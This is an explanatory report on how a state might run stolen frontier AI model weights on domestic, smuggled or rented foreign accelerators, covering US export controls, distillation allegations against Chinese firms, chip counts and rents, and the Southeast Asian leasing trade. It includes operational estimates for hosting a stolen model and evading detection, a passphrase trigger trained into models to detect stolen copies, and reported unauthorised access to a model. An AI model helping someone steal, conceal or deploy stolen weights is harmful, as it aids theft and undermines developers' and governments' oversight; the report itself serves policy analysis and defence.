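# Running stolen AI models on rented and third-country computing power

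## What does running a stolen model involve, and why do it abroad?

A finished large AI model is a file of numbers called weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American policy research institute RAND, uses the term for all the parameters a model learns from its data, and engineers mostly use it the same way. Developers produce the weights by training, which means passing huge amounts of text and other data through many chips working closely together, for weeks or months, and adjusting the numbers a little at each step. In inference, somebody loads the finished weights onto a machine, enters a question or a task, and gets back an answer or an action. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field. A thief who copies the weights can go straight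 to inference without paying for training.

Inference still requires special hardware. Accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 or B300, are chips that perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel and keep the weights in fast memory next to the processor. An ordinary server could do the same arithmetic, but far too slowly to be useful. The largest models' weights do not fit in one accelerator's memory, so a small group of chips usually holds one running copy. Each additional copy needs its own group, and the groups do not need to exchange data. In a training run, by contrast, the chips must exchange results constantly, and one slow link delays them all.

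Most people who use AI send a question to a company's service and see only the reply, while the weights stay on the company's machines. Cloud companies also sell infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents machines by the hour and chooses what software to run on them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer it, and so do neoclouds, which mainly rent out accelerators. This kind of rental matters for a stolen model because the renter has to supply its own copy of the weights. The renter also needs software that fits the model's design, but a competent engineering team can write it, and free programs already exist for running models of broadly similar design.

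Once a model's weights have been stolen, they are easy to send abroad. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI has published, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second line can carry in a little over six hours. Getting the file out of the developer's network unnoticed may take much longer and is surely the hard part. Accelerators are harder to move than weights. They are heavy and expensive, pass through customs, and need a building with a large power supply and cooling.

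### What the export controls attach to

American chip controls depend on that physical fact. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls and decides whether a seller needs a license based on the chip's computing power, destination, user and intended use. It measures computing power by total processing performance, roughly a chip's peak operations per second in trillions multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The rules are strictest for the D:5 countries, which are under a US arms embargo and include China and Russia. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies to which nobody may ship controlled goods without a license. The rules cover chips made outside the United States with American technology, including accelerators from Taiwanese factories.

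All of these tests apply when a chip is sold or shipped. If a Malaysian data center lawfully buys and installs accelerators, a customer in another country who logs in a year later moves no goods. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS built its powers around the movement of physical goods, which left it unclear whether the bureau could police cloud contracts at all. When Stanciuc wrote in August 2026, a Chinese company risked prosecution if it smuggled Nvidia's best chips but could rent the same chips by the hour in Thailand or Malaysia without breaking American law. The November 2026 rule has since extended controls to such rentals.

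The US government has also occasionally applied export controls to models. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models, Mythos and Fable 5, to US citizens, and the company took both off the market, according to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Such an order restricts a company that offers access to a model but can't stop a thief who already has the file, which is why so much of the debate about stolen models is about hardware.

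### Stolen weights and distilled copies

"AI theft" can mean either copying a model's weights or distillation, and American officials often call both theft. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The stronger model's weights never leave its owner's machines.

Almost everything on the public record concerns distillation. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory warning that companies based in China were distilling the leading American models (NSA, 2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since at least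 late 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Moonshot alone had allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5. The companies hid where their traffic came from by spreading requests over many accounts and going through resellers and a grey market of proxies.

The agencies were more careful about the role of the Chinese state. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them. Lyngaas reported for CNN, in *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, that China's embassy in Washington called the allegation a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry. Lyngaas also quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatening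 sanctions.

Distillation is hard to punish partly because it is not always improper. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, praised "legitimate" distillation in July 2026 as a way to make smaller and more efficient models, and condemned only the large-scale, covert kind. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough for a company to sue over it (*AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, 2026). Copying a secret weight file is legally much simpler, because US law on trade secrets and economic espionage already covers it.

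Kratsios maintained in an April 2026 memorandum that a distilled copy lacks the original's full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He had an obvious reason to belittle such copies, and Kimi K3, which he accused Moonshot of building partly by distillation, scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American systems, by Stanciuc's account. Benchmarks overstate some models' abilities, and nobody outside Moonshot can easily tell how much of K3's ability came from distillation rather than the company's own work. However good a distilled copy is, whoever has the stolen file has the original model, with everything it can do, including abilities that its developer never offered to the public.

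For the question of where to run the thing, the two cases come apart almost completely. A company that distills needs accelerators for training, because it has to build a model out of the answers it has gathered. It then owns a new set of weights, which it can publish under its own name, as Moonshot did. If it rents machines abroad, it may have to hide its nationality, but hardly its model. A state with stolen weights needs no training run to begin, and it has every reason to keep quiet about what it is running. (The two can also meet, since a thief could distill the stolen model in private, with no proxies and no account limits, and end up with a copy that is easier to explain.)

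### Has anyone stolen the weights of a leading model?

No confirmed case was public as of early December 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recorded none up to December 2025, and the incidents that have come to light each lack at least one element of such a case.

The best-known prosecution is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a federal jury in San Francisco convicted early in 2026 on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents about Google's AI infrastructure, rather than a model, according to SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026). In April 2026 Davies (2026), in *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report*, described a group of unauthorised users who had reportedly gained access to Mythos,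 a model that Anthropic had considered too capable at hacking to release publicly. In June a source told Albergotti that the White House suspected a China-linked group of also gaining access, though it was unclear which organisation that was or how it got in. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised the matter in their talks about the export controls. Even if both reports are right, gaining access to a model is different from having a copy of it, because someone with an illicit login can query the model only until the developer closes the account.

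Criminals have stolen models less advanced than frontier ones. Google's threat analysts described a case in which attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to release them unless it paid (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). The same analysts found a Chinese state group targeting AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*). Seven months earlier, Google had said in *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by the advanced hacking groups that usually work for states.

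This record offers little comfort, because an intelligence service that had the weights of a leading model would gain nothing by announcing it, and the developer might not know or might not say. RAND's 2024 study, the standard early work on who could steal weights, sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs up to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and concluded that defending against the strongest class would take years of further work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers now commit to protecting their weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. RAND ranks crime syndicates well below the leading intelligence services. The theft is hypothetical, but people who study the defenses take it seriously.

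### Four places to run it

A government that has the file can run the model on its own country's chips, smuggled chips, chips rented from an operator in a third country, or chips in a country with a friendly government.

Domestic chips offer the most privacy, since the state controls the building and everyone who enters it. They can also handle inference. Huawei's cloud business was serving DeepSeek's R1 model on Huawei's own Ascend accelerators by February 2025. A stolen American model would need some adaptation, because its developer will have tuned it for other hardware, but that is ordinary engineering. The main problem is that China has too few chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, December 2026) compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms. If Washington is lenient, it expects the American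 total to peak at seven times the Chinese one in 2027. If Washington cracks down on smuggling and remote access and withdraws its licenses for Nvidia's H200 chip, it expects the ratio to double from six to twelve. Some of that increase may come from American growth, but the estimate suggests that Chinese firms get much of their computing power through channels the United States could close. However, Tencent said in May 2026 that China's shortage of AI chips was easing, according to a briefing that ran with The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster* (2026).

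Smuggled chips let a state run a stolen model at home on better hardware than domestic chips provide. No foreign operator is involved once the chips arrive, and Nvidia chips probably suit a stolen American model better than Ascend chips do. But smugglers deliver in irregular batches and charge a premium, each shipment exposes someone to prosecution, and the buyer can't get the manufacturer's help when a rack fails.

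Renting from an operator in a third country avoids most of this. The chips are already there, lawfully imported, with power and cooling running, and the customer pays only for the hours it uses. But the state has to put the stolen model, a highly sensitive file, on someone else's machine, in a country whose government may cooperate with the United States.

A thief could try to get around that problem by running the model in a friendly country, but a country that would reliably shelter a stolen model will struggle to obtain the chips, because American officials decide where advanced accelerators may go partly by judging which governments would let them be diverted to China. The November 2026 rule added license requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion. The thief would want a government that would look away but that Washington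 has still trusted with the hardware. Such countries may exist, but there cannot be many, and a host would lose its supply of chips if a case were discovered.

### Reasons to go, reasons to stay

The most obvious reason to run a stolen model abroad is that chips are scarce at home. Every accelerator a government sets aside for the model is one that its own companies cannot use, and renting chips abroad avoids that tradeoff. Speed is a nearly as obvious reason, because a stolen model loses its advantage as its developer releases better ones. A rental contract can start almost at once, while a new data center takes a long time to build and equip.

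Running a stolen model abroad gives a state only limited deniability. If the state used the model for hacking, investigators who traced the attack would find a commercial data center in a neutral country and a customer with an unremarkable name. But the data center's operator keeps billing records and network logs that it could give to investigators, which a domestic facility would never do.

The case for serving foreign customers is weaker still, at least as a business. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short overview of model-weight security, Banerjee doubts that a state could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because a government such as Russia's lacks the chips and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. A public service would also risk exposing the theft. Banerjee points out in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* that a developer can train a model to react to a secret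 passphrase, then type that phrase into a suspicious service and see whether the model responds. This test works only if the developer can query the model, so a state could avoid it by keeping its copies for its own analysts and hackers or sharing them with only a few allied governments.

The main reason to run a stolen model at home is secrecy. On foreign machines, the weights are exposed to other countries' intelligence services, which might learn of the theft or copy the weights for themselves. An operator can also cut off a customer overnight, and although the thief would still have the weights, it would lose whatever work depended on the running copies. A government that wants only a handful of copies, for its best hackers or weapons scientists, can surely find enough chips in its own country, even one as short of accelerators as China. Foreign rental starts to make sense when a state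 wants a great many copies soon.

In *AI 2027*, the best-known published scenario of such a theft, the thief runs the model at home. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. Chinese agents steal the weights of the leading American model early in 2027, and China runs it in a vast guarded complex beside a nuclear power station. In the story, China as a whole has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, made up of smuggled chips, older imports and domestic products, and it sends most of its new chips to that complex. Running the model at home makes sense in the story because the government wants to speed up its own AI research, which requires training as well as inference, under the tightest secrecy it can manage. This is only one scenario, and it assumes a thief with a large stock of chips to gather in one place. A government with Russia's resources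 could not copy that plan and might have to use foreign machines to run the model at scale.

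## How many rented chips does a stolen model need?

A renter needs at least enough chips to hold the model in memory. How many more it needs depends on how much work it wants done and how quickly.

### Memory for one copy

The accelerators that run a copy must hold all of its weights at once, along with some working memory for the text in progress:

*memory for one copy = (parameters × bytes per parameter) + working memory*

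The leading American developers do not publish the sizes of their models, so suppose that the stolen one has 2 trillion parameters, though the real figure could be well above or below that. At one byte (eight bits) per parameter, the weights fill 2,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 12 chips. Cloud companies usually rent out such chips in servers of eight, so the renter would need two servers. Their 16 chips have about 2,880 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 880 for working memory.

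The H100, an older chip that many clouds still offer, has only 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights alone would fill 25 of them, and a working copy needs more memory than that, so the renter would probably take four servers. Engineers can also halve the file by rounding each parameter to four bits, usually with a small loss of quality.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for 8-bit weights (2,000 GB) | Chips for 4-bit weights (1,000 GB) |
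|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 25, in practice 32 | 13, in practice 16 |
| B200 | about 180 GB | 12, in practice 16 | 6, in practice 8 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 7, in practice 8 | 4, in practice 8 |

Kimi K3 is a good check on these sums because its size is public. AMD (2026), the American chipmaker, reports that Moonshot stores most of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters in four bits each and some in sixteen, for a total of 1.56 terabytes. AMD ran the model on a single server of eight MI355X chips. The weights took up about two-thirds of each chip's memory, and working memory for one text of a million tokens, the longest K3 accepts, took another 5%.

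K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. Most of its layers contain 896 blocks, called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each token. This saves a lot of arithmetic but no memory, because the next token may use different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded.

Eight B200s have about 1,440 gigabytes of memory, slightly too little for K3. A list of layouts that a user posted on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, therefore gives 16 B200s or eight B300s for one copy. Engineers differ about how much spare memory to leave on older hardware. For the H200, which has more memory than the H100, vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a setup recipe from a free program for running models, uses two servers, while Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* uses four. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators. Spheron, which sells cloud computing,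 dismisses that advice as a footnote in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) and has run K3's successor on a single server of eight B300s. Moonshot's figure suits a business that wants to serve many customers cheaply, but a thief with a few users can ignore it.

### From copies to useful work

One copy of a model can serve many people at once. To produce a token, the chips must read the relevant weights from memory, and they can then apply those weights to dozens of conversations in the same pass. Engineers call this batching. A bigger batch gets more total work out of each chip but slows down each conversation.

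SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, measures this tradeoff in a public benchmark called InferenceX. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, each chip processed 7,855 tokens a second when every user received 30 tokens a second, and only 2,027 when every user received 200. With a figure like this, the number of chips follows from a division:

*chips = tokens the work requires per second ÷ tokens each chip processes per second*

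The answer then has to be rounded up to whole copies.

Most of the 7,855 tokens are old text that the chip has already processed once. The benchmark replays 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the median request contains 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets*. At each step, an agent resends its whole history, including instructions, files it has opened and results of earlier commands. The server caches its earlier calculations and processes only the new text. Anyone who mistook these tokens for newly written text would underestimate the number of chips required by a factor of about 300.

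A thief would also start with worse software than the benchmark uses. Chipmakers and volunteers spend months tuning their programs for a popular open model. SemiAnalysis recorded DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, going from 20 tokens a second per AMD chip to 2,256 in 26 days. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that K3 wrote 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 Nvidia chips, and 370 once engineers added a small helper model that guesses the next few tokens for K3 to check. Someone has to train such a helper for each large model. A state that stole only the weights would have to do the tuning and training itself, in secret, though it could borrow a lot from the public programs if the model's design resembled an open one.

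The same problem makes old chips worse value than you would expect from their memory. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, serve K3 poorly, largely because nobody has written the tuned software, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*.

### Three deployments and their rent

Chip rents were high in late 2026, but sources disagree about how high. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put a B300 at $10.85 an hour and a B200 at $9.52 on 28 November. At 730 hours a month, one B300 costs about $7,900. But SemiAnalysis used hourly rents of $2.26 to $3.00 for a B300 when it estimated the cost of serving K3 in August. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found a median advertised price of $5.45 in November for a group of recent chips, some of them much cheaper than the B300. Late that month, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand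 Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden glut. The costs below use the EconoTimes price, so they are probably near the top of the range. A renter with a long contract might pay a quarter as much.

A team of twenty analysts who put questions to the model needs one copy. The assumed model fits on one B300 server at $63,000 a month, or on two B200 servers at $111,000. Most of that computing capacity would sit idle, because the team needs enough memory to load the model but would rarely keep the chips busy. H100s, which are older, rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, the 32 needed for an 8-bit copy would cost $64,000 a month, slightly more than the single B300 server, and run the model far more slowly.

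Running a thousand agents at once would take about 605 B300 chips, or 76 servers, and cost $4.8 million a month, or $6.60 per agent-hour. This estimate uses K3's measurements as a stand-in for the stolen model's. At 30 tokens a second, an agent takes 15 seconds to write the median 444 tokens. If it spends another 15 seconds waiting for its tools and the server, it sends one request every half-minute. Each request contains about 142,400 tokens, old and new, so each agent needs roughly 4,750 tokens processed per second. A B300 processes 7,855 tokens a second, enough for 1.65 agents.

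Other measurements give far smaller numbers. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes one server of eight B300s serving 384 agents. At that rate, three servers, or 24 chips, would serve a thousand agents for $190,000 a month. DeepSeek's model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is smaller than K3. It also uses working memory very efficiently, so that one server had room for about 43 million tokens of agents' histories. By AMD's figures, its K3 server has room for at most about 50 histories of median length. The DeepSeek agents may also have run more slowly than 30 tokens a second.

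Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a separate benchmark that fixes a minimum speed and counts how many agents a system can sustain. At 30 tokens a second per agent, Nvidia reports 57.5 DeepSeek agents per chip on its GB300, a rack that links 72 chips, and 1.4 per chip on the H200. Artificial Analysis built the H200 set-up itself, so better tuning would probably narrow the fortyfold gap but is unlikely to eliminate it. Inputs in this benchmark averaged about 27,000 tokens, an easier workload than the one in SemiAnalysis's recordings.

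A stolen frontier model would probably start nearer the top of the range than the bottom, because it is likely to be large and the thief's software will be unrefined. Results from the neocloud CoreWeave offer some support for this. When it served K3 on GB200 chips, performance dropped sharply beyond 16 simultaneous sessions, and GB300 chips could sustain only about twice as many. Even so, an intelligence service could easily afford the number of chips in the upper estimate.

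**A national public service** might answer ten questions a day for each of 10 million people. If each question with its background takes 8,000 tokens and each answer takes 1,000, the service handles 900 billion tokens a day, or an average of 10.4 million a second. Evening demand might be twice the average. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B300* measured 3,504 tokens a second per chip on a 1-trillion-parameter model, for conversations of this length and at 50 tokens a second per user. At that rate, the service needs about 6,000 chips to meet evening demand. If the assumed 2-trillion-parameter model runs half as fast, it needs 12,000, at $95 million a month.

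| Deployment | B300 chips | Monthly rent at $10.85 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst team | 8 | $63,000 |
| A thousand agents at once | 24 to 608 | $190,000 to $4.8 million |
| National public service | about 6,000 to 12,000 | $48 million to $95 million |

The public service needs far more chips than the other two. Few operators could supply 12,000 of the newest chips to one customer, and those that could would want to know a good deal about that customer. An order for one server is ordinary, and even 76 servers would be a medium-sized contract for a large neocloud. The size of an order also matters legally, because the November 2026 rule has a threshold that converts into a number of chips.

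### Why the copies can sit in different buildings

Copies of a model can work separately, unlike the chips in a training run, because finished weights do not change. Each request includes all the text the model needs, so a copy in Malaysia can answer it without communicating with a copy in Brazil. SemiAnalysis relies on this independence when it measures capacity. Its benchmark replays each recorded session separately and, according to its *AgentX Methodology*, adds markers to stop unrelated sessions from sharing cached text.

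Agents that cooperate have to communicate, but they exchange ordinary text. At about four characters per token, a history of 142,000 tokens is a little over half a megabyte, less than many photographs. An agent that writes 30 tokens a second sends about 120 bytes a second, which any internet connection can carry.

Within a single copy, however, splitting each of K3's 93 layers across eight chips means the chips must combine their partial results again and again for every token. This requires the very fast links inside a server or rack, so splitting one copy across the internet makes it painfully slow. An operator spreading the model across several locations would therefore put whole copies in each, keeping every copy's eight or 16 chips together.

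Using scattered servers instead of racks usually makes each chip less efficient, though the loss varies a lot by model. A rack of 72 linked chips can divide the experts among more chips and form bigger batches than a server of eight. On Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, SemiAnalysis found that this raised peak throughput per chip by a factor of 3.1. The advantage is much smaller for K3. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* puts the GB300 rack only 32% ahead of the B300 server at 50 tokens a second per user, so a renter using scattered servers would get about a quarter less work from each chip. On MiniMax M3, SemiAnalysis found that separate servers beat racks because the software that distributes requests became a bottleneck.

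Pooling several servers in one building also lets software send each request to the server best placed to handle it. In Nvidia's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark*, a set of such techniques on 24 chips roughly tripled the throughput of a plain system that assigned requests in turn. (Part of that gain came from a helper model, which a lone server could also use.) Routing helps in large part because a server can reuse text it has already processed and cached. In SemiAnalysis's example of a late request in a long session, the server takes 234,900 tokens from its cache and processes only 1,600 new ones. If the agent moved to another site at that point, the new server would have to process the whole history, nearly 150 times as much text. An agent can therefore start at any site but should stay there, so a site with idle chips can't efficiently take over sessions from an overloaded one.

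Spreading 76 servers across 20 sites instead of one also adds administrative work. The state has to manage 20 contracts, call on 20 sets of engineers when machines fail, and deal with different networks and billing systems, while its own staff keep the software matched across all the sites.

The worst drawback of spreading copies across many operators is probably the risk of a leak, since every copy needs the complete weights and each extra site is another place they could leak from. The theft is also more likely to be discovered, and a single operator who talks is enough to expose it. If, for illustration, each operator independently had a 2% chance of discovering the theft in a year, the chance of it staying hidden that year would be 98% with one operator and 67% with 20.

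## How have Chinese companies rented restricted chips in third countries?

Chinese companies have rented restricted American accelerators abroad for years, mostly in Southeast Asia, to train and run their own models. A state that wanted foreign machines for a stolen model would therefore be entering an established market. The known cases are all commercial leases, and none involves a government running stolen weights. But these leases show that operators in third countries will provide thousands of advanced chips to Chinese customers, and until 19 November 2026 the operators could usually do so without breaking American law.

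### A gap as old as the controls

The United States first barred sales of Nvidia's best chips to China in October 2022. The rules did not specifically forbid renting the chips through the cloud, and *Loopholes Help Chinese Companies Get US Chips* recounts that the Financial Times soon found Chinese AI companies doing so. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were also offering Chinese customers Nvidia servers in data centers outside China.

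The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" would have treated Chinese companies' rental of restricted chips in third countries as an indirect violation of the export ban, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. That left Chinese companies free to use H100-class chips abroad as long as a compliant third party owned and managed them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*. Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, were the most visible companies training new models this way.

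Nvidia defended the practice in a statement quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*. A spokesperson said that the export rules allow clouds outside controlled countries "by design", and that America must not lose the rest of Asia to foreign competitors after losing China. The spokesperson added that Nvidia clears every cloud partner before supplying it with chips. That clearance applies to the company that buys the servers, but the buyer may know much less about its customers than Nvidia knows about the buyer.

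### How a deal works

The operator is usually a data center or telecommunications company in a country where American rules allow the sale. It buys the servers, supplies the building, power and cooling, and remains the legal owner. The Chinese developer leases the machines, so no restricted chip enters China.

In one Indonesian deal, the server supplier Aivres sold 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips to the telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack links 72 chips, for a total of 2,304. Aivres had found Indosat a customer before the purchase, according to Wall Street Journal reporting retold in 3dtested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The customer was INF Tech, a Chinese startup whose founder also heads the AI institute at Fudan University. Representatives of the university reportedly sat in on the negotiations.

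Operators like this business because it can pay well. At the late-November price of $9.52 an hour for a B200, a similar chip, 2,304 chips would earn about $16 million a month if they were always rented. Even at a quarter of that price, the rent would cover the cost of the servers in about two years, not counting power and staff.

3dtested calls 2,304 chips a relatively small number compared with the data centers of companies like OpenAI. That is true for training a leading model, but 2,304 chips are plenty for inference. At 16 chips per copy, each rack could hold four copies of the 2-trillion-parameter model assumed earlier, so the whole purchase could hold 128. Because such leases were legal, nobody in the chain needed to hide the tenant's nationality. A state with stolen weights would have far more to conceal, so these deals probably make renting chips abroad look easier than it would be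 for that state.

Once the lease begins, the tenant's engineers log in, install their software and send over their data. A training set with a lot of images and video can run to a petabyte, which would take about three months to send on a one-gigabit-per-second line, so flying disks out may be quicker. The finished weights are hundreds of times smaller, and the tenant can send them back over the network in hours. A state that already had the weights would not need to move a training set. It would send the weights out as one large file, and after that mostly text.

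Renting has drawbacks for a developer. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*, which covers the generation of chips after Blackwell, lists limited allocations, cross-border delays, little freedom to customize the machines and sometimes a queue. These problems are serious in training, where a developer needs many chips at once and wants to tune them to work together. They matter less for inference, because someone who waits 15 seconds for an answer will hardly notice an extra fraction of a second, and copies of the model can start on whatever servers are free.

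### How large is the trade?

Nscale, a British neocloud, has the largest group of leases with a published value. Its deals with Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Tencent, are worth about $3 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. Sources told the newspaper that Tencent would use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia, which matches the previous section's lower estimate for a public service with 10 million users.

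At the late-November price of $10.85 an hour, $3 billion would rent about 32,000 B300s for a year. At $3 an hour, the top of the range SemiAnalysis used in August, it would rent about 114,000.

The best count for the region as a whole comes from the New York Times, whose reporters used investment filings, trade records and industry data to examine 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) recounts their finding that companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of the 85. By the end of September 2026, American investors, including big banks and state pension managers, had put almost $7.5 billion into China-linked companies that build, supply or run the region's data centers.

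This is a fairly rough count of buildings and doesn't give the number of chips. A site with a part-Chinese owner may have few Chinese tenants, and a site with one small Chinese customer counts as much as one that ByteDance fills. The customers include Alibaba, which co-founded an AI laboratory with military ties, where researchers have worked on automating cyberattacks and simulating war games. This is an indirect link to the Chinese state, and it falls far short of showing that the military has used rented chips.

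People often confuse renting restricted chips with smuggling them, which is estimated separately. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up inside China. That is roughly 750,000 chips if each takes about two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. SemiAnalysis finds that far more chips leave the countries that make and assemble them than are installed in data centers outside China.

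Customs records also suggest that restricted servers reach China through third countries. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records the first country it goes to. Ordinary servers fall under the same customs code, so Nanos and colleagues also look at prices. Servers coming through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. The researchers estimate the trade visible in these records at $11 billion or more in 2026, excluding chips that Malaysian companies own and rent to remote users.

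### Kimi K3 and the August 2026 review

The rental trade became a political problem after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of also accessing the same chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Stanciuc, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, writes that the official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department. A few days later, BIS enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese companies access Nvidia hardware overseas.

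The staff set out to list the countries whose black markets send restricted chips into China, which is normal work for an enforcement office, and also the countries where Chinese companies use the chips remotely, which was then legal. The rest of the government's policy was also inconsistent. Commerce had shelved a draft rule that would have limited sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and Trump had cleared exports to China of the H200, a chip that his own officials said smugglers were moving.

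Technical evidence about K3 came in November, in Will DePue's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, from Unemployment Labs. DePue examined the weights that Chinese developers had published. Before training starts, a program fills a new model with initial values, and traces of these survive in the finished weights. DePue recovered the traces and searched for the combinations of hardware and settings that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, while the same companies' earlier models matched the older Hopper generation. For K3 and one DeepSeek model, DePue confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips.

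This is good evidence that Moonshot had access to Blackwell chips. Unemployment Labs cautions that the fingerprint identifies the hardware that created the weights, which suggests but doesn't prove that Blackwell chips also did the training. The fingerprint can't show where the chips were, since a rented chip in Thailand and a smuggled one in Shanghai should produce the same values. The only evidence for the Thai connection is therefore the official's statement. If the official was right, sites in third countries have already helped to build a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and running a finished model there would be easier.

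### The market before and after the rule

Nvidia began limiting the trade before the government did. By 9 November 2026 it was requiring its cloud partners to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers, and the black-market price of a B300 rack had risen to $2.8 million (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). This requirement does not cap the total computing power that Chinese companies can rent. A partner can keep all its Chinese customers if it signs enough others, and a Chinese customer that one partner turns away can go to another that has room for more.

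A scandal had broken over the ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the founder of Megaspeed, a neocloud that had become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Chinese AI companies feared that Washington would respond by restricting remote access to chips, so they tried to reserve foreign capacity first. The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, described a major Chinese cloud provider discussing whether to reserve chips overseas and smaller AI developers considering approaches to big rental companies in Southeast Asia.

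On November 19, 2026, BIS issued a rule requiring licenses for data centers abroad that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. Some sellers then went further than either the government or Nvidia. A week after the rule, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that, according to CNBC's sources, these sellers had told neoclouds they would supply no chips if any of the capacity was for Chinese renters.

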